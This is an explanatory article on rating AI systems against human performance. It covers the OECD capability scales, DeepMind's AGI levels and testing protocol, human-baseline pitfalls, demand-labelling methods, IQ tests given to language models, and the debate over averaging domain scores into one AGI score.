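The levels rise as the surroundings get messier and the objects get harder to handle. A factory robot arm can work quickly without breaks and still be at level 2, because engineers have arranged the factory around it. A level-2 robot can handle blocks scattered within a known area, but it struggles with slippery or elastic objects and with sliding an object into a tight space.

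Efficiency matters more at the higher levels. A level-4 robot can finish a job within a strict time limit but is less efficient than a person. A level-5 robot matches a skilled person under the same limit and also refuses tasks that are beyond its abilities. Neither level had adequate benchmarks in 2024, so the experts would have needed other evidence, presumably from physical trials, to rate a robot at level 4 or 5.

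A system rated at a low level may still have a large economic effect. The OECD notes that employers can often standardise the objects and the workplace, and a level-2 robot may then be good enough to replace people.

### Weaknesses that the OECD reports

All nine ratings are 2 or 3, partly because of how the teams built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what remained difficult at the top, so state-of-the-art systems were almost bound to land somewhere in the middle. A 2 for manipulation and a 2 for metacognition don't show that AI is equally far from people in both domains. Ratings can be compared over time only if the level descriptions stay the same. If the teams rewrote the lower levels every few years in the same way, AI could improve enormously and still score 2 or 3.

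The scales are inconsistent about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up false information. Systems overcome it at level 5, the top level, on the knowledge scale. Critical thinking also appears only at level 5 on the language scale, but on the metacognition scale systems should evaluate their own knowledge critically at level 3. A model that stopped making things up would therefore meet part of level 3 on one scale and part of level 5 on two others. The OECD attributes this to experts' different views of how hard the problem is, and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales. Until then, an average of a system's levels on the nine scales would mean very little.

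The OECD acknowledges that the scales also differ in whether they compare AI with average people or with experts. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population, while level 5 requires work comparable to that of "world-class human creators", such as an autobiography that becomes an international bestseller. Level 5 for vision requires only normal human sight, so most adults would get a 5 for vision and a 4 for creativity. For social interaction, level 5 includes "unlimited, adaptive social memory", which nobody has.

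The OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but no human would meet it as the levels are currently described.

### Revisions and the AI Exposure Measure

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. It also planned a monthly survey of experts, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, and a workshop to decide which levels most needed new tests. Work on the tests would start in 2027.

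It isn't clear how much of this has happened. In *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice that was on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion site, by February 2026, the OECD's team still called the indicators a beta version and named updating them as a priority for the year. In June 2026, the project's home page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, had no new edition of the ratings and didn't mention the survey or the workshop, though either could have gone ahead without being announced there.

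In May 2026, the OECD published the AI Exposure Measure, which compares AI's abilities with the requirements of different occupations. The OECD explained the general approach in an earlier chapter, using O*NET, a US database of about 900 occupations. Teaching, for instance, requires language, social interaction and problem solving at some of the highest levels. A job's "capability gap" is the distance between what the job requires and what AI can do across the nine domains. A small gap means high potential exposure to AI.

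Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Food preparation and serving may have a small total gap, even though robots were only at level 2, because the work makes modest demands in most domains. If so, a single large gap in manipulation might be enough to prevent the job from being automated, but it would not be visible in the total. The OECD doesn't present the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices.

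The OECD abstract compares occupations with "current AI systems" but doesn't date the ratings it uses. The only published set on the project's page that June was from November 2024. If the abstract uses that set, its information on "current" systems was already eighteen months old.

Some of the 2024 judgements were certainly out of date by then, most clearly the one on mathematical reasoning. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Its problems use standard mathematical terms, which makes them level 2 on the OECD's scale, so level 1 no longer seems right for language models. The view that they can't reason analytically, which nearly kept them from getting a 3 for language, also seems outdated.

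The experts also wrote that language models seemed unable to advance human thought, because they learn from what people have already written. Language models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

The example of a level-5 metacognition task was probably too easy for its level. The task is to find a file with a name related to an eclipse and email it to someone named Jason, while working out what counts as similar enough and whether the email system is accessible. AI agents that operate a computer now do this kind of task routinely, but they probably haven't reached level 5, because its description also includes juggling long-term goals and deciding when to delegate or give up.

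The complaint that language models can't keep learning seems to have remained valid for longer, since GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Performance on mathematics and office errands is not evidence for or against the ratings on the two robot scales.

### Levels defined by percentiles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind took a different approach in *Levels of AGI*. They defined most of their levels by how many people a system outperforms:

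| Level | Name | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so for writing in English the reference group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues also rate narrow and general systems separately. They called the chess program Stockfish a superhuman narrow AI and the ChatGPT of 2023 an emerging general one. Under their scheme, the logistics planner could be both superhuman and narrow, while it gets only a 2 on the OECD's scale.

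The two schemes show the usual trade-off between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced ratings. Percentile ratings are easier to compare across tasks, because "Expert" means the 90th percentile in both translation and tax law, whereas level 3 on one OECD scale has no fixed relation to level 3 on another. But knowing that a robot can set a table and can't unload a dishwasher gives a reader a much better idea of what it would be like to own than "50th percentile of skilled adults" does.

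The usual objection to *Levels of AGI* is that it has no test battery. The OECD describes such definitions as abstract and hard to measure. Morris and colleagues discussed what a good benchmark would need but left building one to later work. Without an agreed list of tasks, two people who accept every threshold in the table can judge a system on different tasks and disagree about whether it is "competent" in general.

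Even with a list of tasks, each task would need its own reference group. For chess, "skilled adults" could mean everyone who knows the rules or everyone with a tournament rating. Researchers would then have to test enough people from that group to find where the percentiles fall. The later DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues gives a procedure for doing this.

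## Measuring people and deciding who counts as average

A rating such as "better than 90% of people" requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a reference group on the same tasks as the AI system. To collect one, researchers decide which people the group should represent, recruit a sample of them, give them the tasks under fixed conditions, and score their answers the same way they score the AI system's.

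*RAIL* (2026), a test battery for AI models that process sound, tested people on a small scale. It drew 20 items for each of 32 narrow abilities, 640 in all, and gave 24 people 100 items each, so that every item received between two and five answers. It then scored the models on the same 640 items with the same procedure. This gives a usable human average but not a precise percentile. Each person answered only about three items per ability, and each person represents about four percentile points, so the results can't distinguish a system at the 97th percentile from one at the 99th.

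Some baselines are meant only to show that people can solve a task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which was enough to show that untrained people can solve every puzzle, but not what share of people can.

### What spoils a baseline

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed how AI evaluations measure human performance. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, summarise the common faults it found as small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and for models, and no statement of uncertainty. The people who are easy to recruit tend to be graduate students, collaborators and paid online workers, who may be far from average on the abilities being tested.

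Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people produced it. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but a reader can't tell.

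They also measured how much such details matter. In their main online study, 100 people answered questions from ten benchmarks, each cut down to two possible answers. The researchers varied how long people saw the picture and whether they read the question beforehand:

| Picture shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
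| As long as the person liked | After the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as the person liked | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the first row of the table and only 6 beat the people in the last. On one benchmark, the gap between conditions reached 24 points. These figures are extreme, since nobody would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse for an ordinary baseline. But even with unlimited time, whether the question came before or after the picture made a 5-point difference, and designers could easily choose either order without mentioning it. Answer format mattered more. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on a subset of items, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

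The oddest result is on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. The published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best, when guessing would give 50%. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the details were probably too small to see on their screens. The published score may well be right for people who can zoom. So whether a model that scores 80% on V* is above or below human level depends on which group it should be compared with.

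A newer problem is that the people may have help from AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected baseline answers from 424 people on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and let them use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, compared Claude Opus 4.8 working alone with two people per task who could use a coding assistant running the same model. The stronger of the two people beat the model on most tasks, so people apparently still added something. An employer might reasonably want this comparison, since staff will have the assistant too, but it doesn't measure human ability.

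Better reporting would at least make these choices visible. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI system's. Developers who collected no human baseline explain why one would not have been appropriate or feasible. This reporting doesn't improve a bad sample, but it lets readers see when a human baseline comes from only two people using a coding assistant.

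### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure. First, researchers test the system on a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. Then they give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The test items should stay private to prevent contamination, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and results.

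The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want to capture a wide range of human ability, but they also want the ratings to be relevant to real-world work, which often needs knowledge people learn in school.

Sampling only adults with a diploma changes the average. Suppose a third of a country's adults lack a diploma and all of them would score below a certain system. If the system beats 50% of the people in DeepMind's sample, it beats 67% of all adults. The real shift would be smaller, because many people without diplomas would beat the system. The protocol also doesn't specify a country, and a diploma means different things in different places.

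Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the system's inner workings and its parts may not be separable. This rule is hard to apply because psychologists usually restrict tools when they test people. A researcher can give the people a search engine and a calculator or remove such tools from the AI system, and the two choices could produce quite different percentiles. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, comparing it to concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

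They leave open how to combine results from several tasks into one score per faculty. A simple method is to average them, and a more sophisticated one is *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that use the same set of answers to estimate both how able each test taker is and how difficult each item is. Either way, they want an estimate of uncertainty, partly because an AI system can give very different results when it repeats a task.

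The protocol's sample profiles are hypothetical, as are the human scores behind them. One system has marked weaknesses, another beats the median person on every faculty, and a third beats the best person on every faculty. The profiles illustrate how to read results and are not evidence about any real system.

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest to build some of the missing tests on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes and covered the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants could try their tests on a set of leading models.

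*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes an entry that won a prize for executive functions. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes midway. After spending five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, a Claude Haiku model output that this was "a critical mistake" but kept building. The other set is simplified Pokémon-style battles in which the player must work out which creatures beat which. These were harder for the models, but the five people who tried them found them "quite trivial".

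That is good evidence that some models fail at something easy for people. A profile needs more, because results from five people who all find a game trivial can't establish the median or the 90th percentile. The contest rewarded new tests, but someone still has to recruit a large, representative sample of people to take them.

### Labelling what each item demands

DeepMind's method requires new human testing whenever the tasks change. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, which rates the test items instead. A language model takes each item and its scoring rules and uses written rubrics to rate the item on 18 kinds of demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. The ratings don't use any data on how AI systems performed.

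Most of the 18 demands are abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds. Five are kinds of knowledge, from everyday customs to the natural sciences. The other two describe the item itself. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere, and *volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to finish it.

The data that Romero and colleagues use include an item from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. It gives a formula for men's walking, n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps per minute and P is the length of a step in metres. Bernard's steps are 0.80 metres long, and the student has to find his speed. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he covers 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. The item requires quantitative reasoning and some reading, but almost no understanding of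 what Bernard is thinking. An item about a misunderstanding between friends could have the same pass rate but the opposite demands, and an overall percentage correct would hide that difference.

These labels are criterion-referenced, so they can't show how a system ranks among people. Zhou and colleagues had a rule of thumb that each level should be about ten times rarer in the population than the one below, but they hadn't calibrated it against people.

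### From labels to the world population

Romero and colleagues try to supply the missing calibration by tying the labels to their population scale, L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of humanity that would succeed. With B = 10, an item that 5% of people solve sits at level 1.3. Only 19% of the PISA sample got Bernard's speed right. If the same share of humanity could do it, the item would sit at 0.72. (When they fit the scales to data, Romero and colleagues add half a level to every item, which makes no difference to B.)

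Researchers need to collect human data only once. If they know what share of people can meet each level of each demand, they can label the tasks in a new benchmark by demand level and place an AI system's results on a human scale, even if no person has taken the benchmark.

The human data come from five sources, limited to items that people can answer from text alone:

| Source | People tested | Items used |
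|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, an international maths and science test | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests | Nearly 97,000 people, about 75% of them in the US, and about 145,000 in a later study | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test of AI reliability | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

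These samples are large by the standards of AI research, but none represents the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore use a language model to adjust the results. They give the model each item, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. It then estimates the chance that "a randomly sampled human worldwide in 2025" would answer correctly, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health.

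This reference group includes babies and people with dementia, so its average is well below that of DeepMind's adults with diplomas.

For each demand, Romero and colleagues then find B, the factor by which the share of successful people shrinks with each level up. They keep only the items for which that demand is the highest (or tied for it), average the estimated difficulty at each labelled level, and draw a straight line through the averages. If the slope is m, then B = 10^m.

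| Demand | Calibrated B | Fit of the line (R², where 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | 0.65 |
| Attention and scanning | 17.19 | 0.86 |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 0.77 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.17 | 0.98 |
| Atypicality | 2.99 | 0.12 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.74 | 0.57 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.60 | 0.43 |
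| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 0.67 |

If these figures are right, the rule of thumb was very inaccurate for most demands. Going up one level of volume cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of 32, while going up one level of spatial reasoning cuts it by only about a fifth. If a system reached level 4 on both scales, far fewer people could match its result on volume than on spatial reasoning.

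The lines aren't very reliable, though. Each one passes through at most five averages, and the one for atypicality barely fits. For modelling other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, which would mean that items with higher labels are easier. Romero and colleagues suspect they had too few items at levels 3 and 4. Their table gives no base for that demand, so the scale closest to emotional ability has no usable conversion to human terms.

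### Can a language model estimate how everyone else would do?

All of this depends on the language model's estimate of p. Romero and colleagues checked it by hiding an answer they already knew. They gave a model the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and had it predict the rate for the full sample. Five models took part. A natural comparison is with the laziest possible method, which is to assume that the full sample does exactly as well as the subgroup:

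| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, copying the subgroup | Correlation, language models | Correlation, copying the subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 points | — | 0.76–0.83 | — |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR the models do well, and the best one more than halves the error. On TIMSS they are no better than copying. Two of the five have slightly smaller errors, three have larger ones, and all five are worse at putting the items in order of difficulty. (The comparison is rough, because the two sets of averages weight the groups differently.)

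The check is also much easier than extrapolating from ICAR participants to all of humanity, which includes the many people who never finished school. It only extrapolates from American women to all ICAR participants, a sample that already includes those women and in which everyone took the same test.

The true rate for humanity as a whole is unknown, so the errors that Romero and colleagues report at this stage seem to be the gaps between a model's estimate for the world and the actual rate among the people who took the test. A small gap isn't obviously good, because a model that just repeated the test-takers' rate would have no gap at all. But the gaps do show that the models disagree. On the UK Biobank items, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the participants' rates by an average of 18 points, and Grok 3's by 41, so the two models' estimates must differ from each other by an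 average of about 23 points or more. On TIMSS, DeepSeek's average gap was 9 points, and the other four models' were 43 to 45.

Disagreements of this size matter most for hard items, because the level scale is logarithmic. Suppose 45% of participants solve an item, and both models adjust that figure downwards by their average UK Biobank gaps. DeepSeek's estimate for the world population would then be 27% and Grok's 4%. With B = 10, the item's level would be 0.57 using DeepSeek's estimate and 1.40 using Grok's.

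The errors also follow a cultural pattern. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters. The correlation between estimated and actual difficulty was about 0.59 in the cluster dominated by Western and English-speaking countries, but about 0.02 in the cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. The researchers take this as a sign that the method fails predictably rather than at random. That seems fair, but it's still a problem for a scale meant to represent the world, since most people don't live in countries like those in the first cluster.

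Romero and colleagues argue more broadly that the choice of reference matters little once the scale is fixed. The metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and it would measure tables just as well if the surveyors had got that distance wrong. This defence works for comparing one AI system with another, but not for claiming that a system is above the human average, because that is a claim about people and is false if the estimate of p is wrong.

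### Profiles from labelled items, without a human sample

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses demand labels without attempting the last step. It compares an AI system to a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was.

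The researchers wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, label about 19,500 items from existing benchmarks. The models' labels didn't agree for two capabilities, so the researchers dropped those. They merged the other 16 into eight, because items that require one capability often require others as well.

To infer a profile, they look at which items a system passed and failed. For each capability an item requires, the system has a margin:

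m = c − d

Here c is the system's capability and d is the item's demand. The margins combine into a single number z, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The combination rule leans towards the weakest capability:

z = α − ln(average of e^(−m))

The constant α is the same for every system. In an invented example with α = 0, a system has a margin of +2 for language and −2 for planning on one item. Simple averaging would give z = 0 and a 50% chance of success. The rule gives z ≈ −1.3 and a 21% chance, because strength in language doesn't make up for weakness in planning.

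Prunty and colleagues tried the method on 20 simulated test takers whose capabilities they had set. It recovered the shape of the capability profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92. This shows that the arithmetic works, but the simulated test takers followed the formula the method assumes, and real AI systems may not.

They then profiled six real systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI:

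| Capability | Average estimate (c) | Accuracy on items that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (tracking things that are out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

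All six profiles are high in knowledge, language and social cognition, and low in planning and reasoning about objects. Scores differ much more between capabilities than between systems, even across the two companies. The main exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 4.25 for planning, while the next best system scored 2.37.

The study also used a questionnaire to measure what jobs demand. In it, 410 employees picked the five most important activities in their jobs and divided 100 points among the capabilities that a "robot helper" would need for each. Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do things) got the most points for nearly every activity. By this measure, current systems have more than enough knowledge for these jobs but lack the planning ability. Prunty and colleagues combine the two sets of results into a suitability score for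 each activity, which they offer as a way to choose what to pilot, not as a probability that the system will succeed.

The shared shape depends a lot on the model behind it. Semantic memory and instrumental reasoning are more than four levels apart, although accuracy on the items that require them differs by only about two points. Nearly every item requires both, so the estimates have to come from how success changes as the demands rise. The three lowest capabilities are also the hardest for the method to separate from the others.

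A more basic problem with reading the profile as a list of strengths and weaknesses is that the levels may not be comparable across capabilities. Prunty and colleagues wrote the levels with the human population loosely in mind, but they don't claim that a level corresponds to a fixed share of people, or that level 4 on one capability is as demanding as level 4 on another. If the rubric for object permanence is stricter than the one for semantic memory, every AI system will look bad at object permanence, and so would people. Prunty and colleagues propose giving human workers selected items from the same battery, which would show whether a low score reflects a weakness in the AI systems or a stricter rubric.

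## Human intelligence tests given to AI systems

Researchers can skip the most expensive part of creating a human baseline by giving AI systems a test that psychologists have already given to a large sample of people. They can then use the publisher's tables to convert an AI system's score into a percentile. But those tables are based on people who took the test under set conditions, and researchers can only approximate those conditions when they test a language model.

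One early attempt, Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, found that ChatGPT had a very high verbal IQ but still made mistakes that the article calls amusing. This result fits poorly with the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 definition of intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, because the definition relies on different abilities being correlated, as they tend to be in people.

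### The Wechsler results of 2024

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave parts of the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All ten took the verbal and memory sub-tests, and the six that accepted more than text also took the visual ones.

| Domain | Sub-tests given | Sub-tests left out |
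|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Similarities (how two words are alike), Vocabulary, Information (general knowledge), Comprehension (common sense and social situations) | None |
| Working memory | Digit Span, Arithmetic, Letter-Number Sequencing | None |
| Perceptual reasoning | Matrix Reasoning (completing a visual pattern), Visual Puzzles (choosing pieces that form a picture), Figure Weights (balancing a pictured scale), Picture Completion (spotting what is missing) | Block Design |
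| Processing speed | None | Symbol Search, Coding, Cancellation |

Block Design requires hands, and the researchers saw no way to give the speed tests and keep the comparison with people valid. Without a speed score, they couldn't calculate an overall IQ for any model.

The researchers turned each test item into a prompt, using the instructions in the test manual. They removed some lines, such as the one telling examinees that they can ask to hear a problem only once more, but kept others, such as "Listen". Some models replied that they were text-based assistants and couldn't hear. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers and used the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

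| Domain | Very superior (130 and above) | In between | Extremely low (69 and below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 8 of 10 models, scoring 132–145 | Gemini Flash (114), Gemini Nano (89) | None |
| Working memory | 9 of 10 models, scoring 139–150 | Gemini Nano (95) | None |
| Perceptual reasoning | None | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (81) | 5 of 6 models, scoring 50–58 |

GPT-4o scored 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning. Only about one person in a thousand in the norm sample had a gap that large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best on the visual tests, scored at the human average on Figure Weights but in the bottom 0.1% on Picture Completion, where all six models got the same score.

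A domain score can hide large differences between the abilities it combines. Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on a device, scored at the 99.9th percentile for general knowledge, the 2nd for vocabulary and the 0.1th for explaining how two words are alike. Together these results gave it a verbal score of 89, near the bottom of the normal range, which on its own would suggest slightly below-average ability in all three.

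### A harder battery without human norms

These results are now dated. The same group's follow-up, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), reprints the Wechsler scores of six of the 2024 models but doesn't give the test to newer ones. The group concludes that human-normed tests have ceilings and floors too severe for tracking advanced AI, and uses a new battery, the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 items in nine sub-tests modelled loosely on Wechsler's. The Wechsler number tasks stop at sequences of eight or nine items, while the new ones go up to 1,600.

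| Sub-test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Reversing a string of digits | 39% | 89% | 100% |
| Algebra described in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| The same kind of algebra in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

The two algebra tests help to explain the low perceptual scores of 2024. Both present the same equations as balanced scales, one in words and the other in pictures. In an easy item, three triangles balance three crosses, and the model must say what balances one triangle. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 35 of the 39 items in words but only 27 in pictures, so it could evidently do most of the reasoning, and much of its trouble was in reading the pictures. A low score on Figure Weights is therefore poor evidence that a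 model can't reason about quantities.

In the table published by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of the 39 items in both formats, so the gap had disappeared within two generations. This makes it hard to believe their interpretation that the gap is a sign of architectural limits that more data and computing power may not overcome. They also describe visual-perceptual organisation as "largely stagnant", which was true of the missing-object test only up to Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model scored the same 53% as the oldest one, but scores then rose with each release. The test has only 49 items, so each score is uncertain by ten points or more in either direction.

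The new battery has a higher ceiling, but it is scaled against other models, not people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering an item correctly are about 52 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. That doesn't show whether it beats the average person at spotting missing objects. Scores on all four memory sub-tests had already reached 100% by Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the researchers expect the battery to need new items and new reference models.

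### How the AGI score awards points

Hendrycks and colleagues use human tests differently. Their AGI score gives each of ten domains, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, up to 10 points, and divides those points among narrower abilities. Most points depend on passing a threshold:

| Sub-test | Points | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | Top grade on US Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take: 1 point for one subject, 2 for two or more |
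| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a logic benchmark, which is the human level |
| Induction | 4 | Raven's matrices (pattern puzzles), described in words for 2 points and shown as pictures for 2. Each format earns 1 point from the 50th human percentile and 2 from the 90th |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test |
| Story recall | 1 | Answers questions about a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences |
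| Avoiding hallucination | 4 | Hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, without search |
| Writing speed | 1 | At least as fast as the average well-educated adult |

Only a few of these rules, such as the one for Raven's matrices, use a human percentile. Others use a human average or a cut-off that the designers chose. A total of 57% therefore means that the system earned 57 of the 100 available points, not that it beats 57% of people.

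| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of sound; most of vision; half of the tasks that combine senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
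| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucination; a third of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, half of perception, part of image and video generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, part of voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

(An earlier version gave GPT-5 58%, and some critics use that figure.)

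A model can score at the bottom of a test because it lacks the required input or because it performs badly even with that input. The GPT-4 in the table scored zero for vision because it could not take in images. GPT-4 Turbo, in the Wechsler study, could process the pictures and still got the lowest possible score. Choosing a model with image input would solve only the first problem for a buyer.

Scores for newer systems would be more useful. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its "frontier model" scores from the original table. The 57% is therefore a 2025 result. The visual scores are probably among the most outdated, because the Gemini models improved so much on visual patterns and algebra problems shown as pictures.

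### The dispute over averaging

Adding the points up and dividing by 100 amounts to an arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores. A mean of this kind lets a strength make up for a weakness, point for point. Suppose one system scores 50 in all ten domains, and another scores 90 in five and 10 in the other five:

| Way of combining | Ten domains at 50 | Five at 90, five at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by ten | 50 | 50 |
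| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean: ten divided by the sum of 1/score | 50 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 50 | 10 |

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system scoring 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage still gets 9 points for the two combined. He asks whether a system that can't retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. With equal weights, such a system could reach 89% overall.

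*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* tries to penalise uneven profiles without choosing one of the four rules. All four belong to a family called power means:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. The paper's overall measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

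| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's drop from 58% to 24% comes mostly from one domain, memory storage, where it scored zero. If it had scored 30% there, with everything else unchanged, its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points to 61%, while its coherence-based score would rise from 24% to about 55%. The paper uses nearly the same example to show that fixing a bottleneck matters. The example also shows that the coherence-based score depends heavily on whether a domain score is zero or merely low.

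A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces each zero with one in a million. GPT-5's 16% results from that choice. If the replacement were 1%, the geometric mean would be 39% and the overall score about 36%. The paper describes the replacement value as the lowest ability the test can detect, but a test scored in whole points out of ten can't detect anything near a millionth.

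To support the 24% figure, the paper notes that GPT-5 variants scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the ARC-AGI-2 scores are percentages of puzzles solved, while the 24% is an average of power means. With a harder or easier set of puzzles, the figures would not have been similar.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a stricter rule. It groups batteries into families, such as reasoning or memory, and counts a system's worst result in each family. The system reaches a level only if it passes that level's threshold in every family and keeps passing when the tests change slightly. The proposal is theoretical and does not rate any actual systems.

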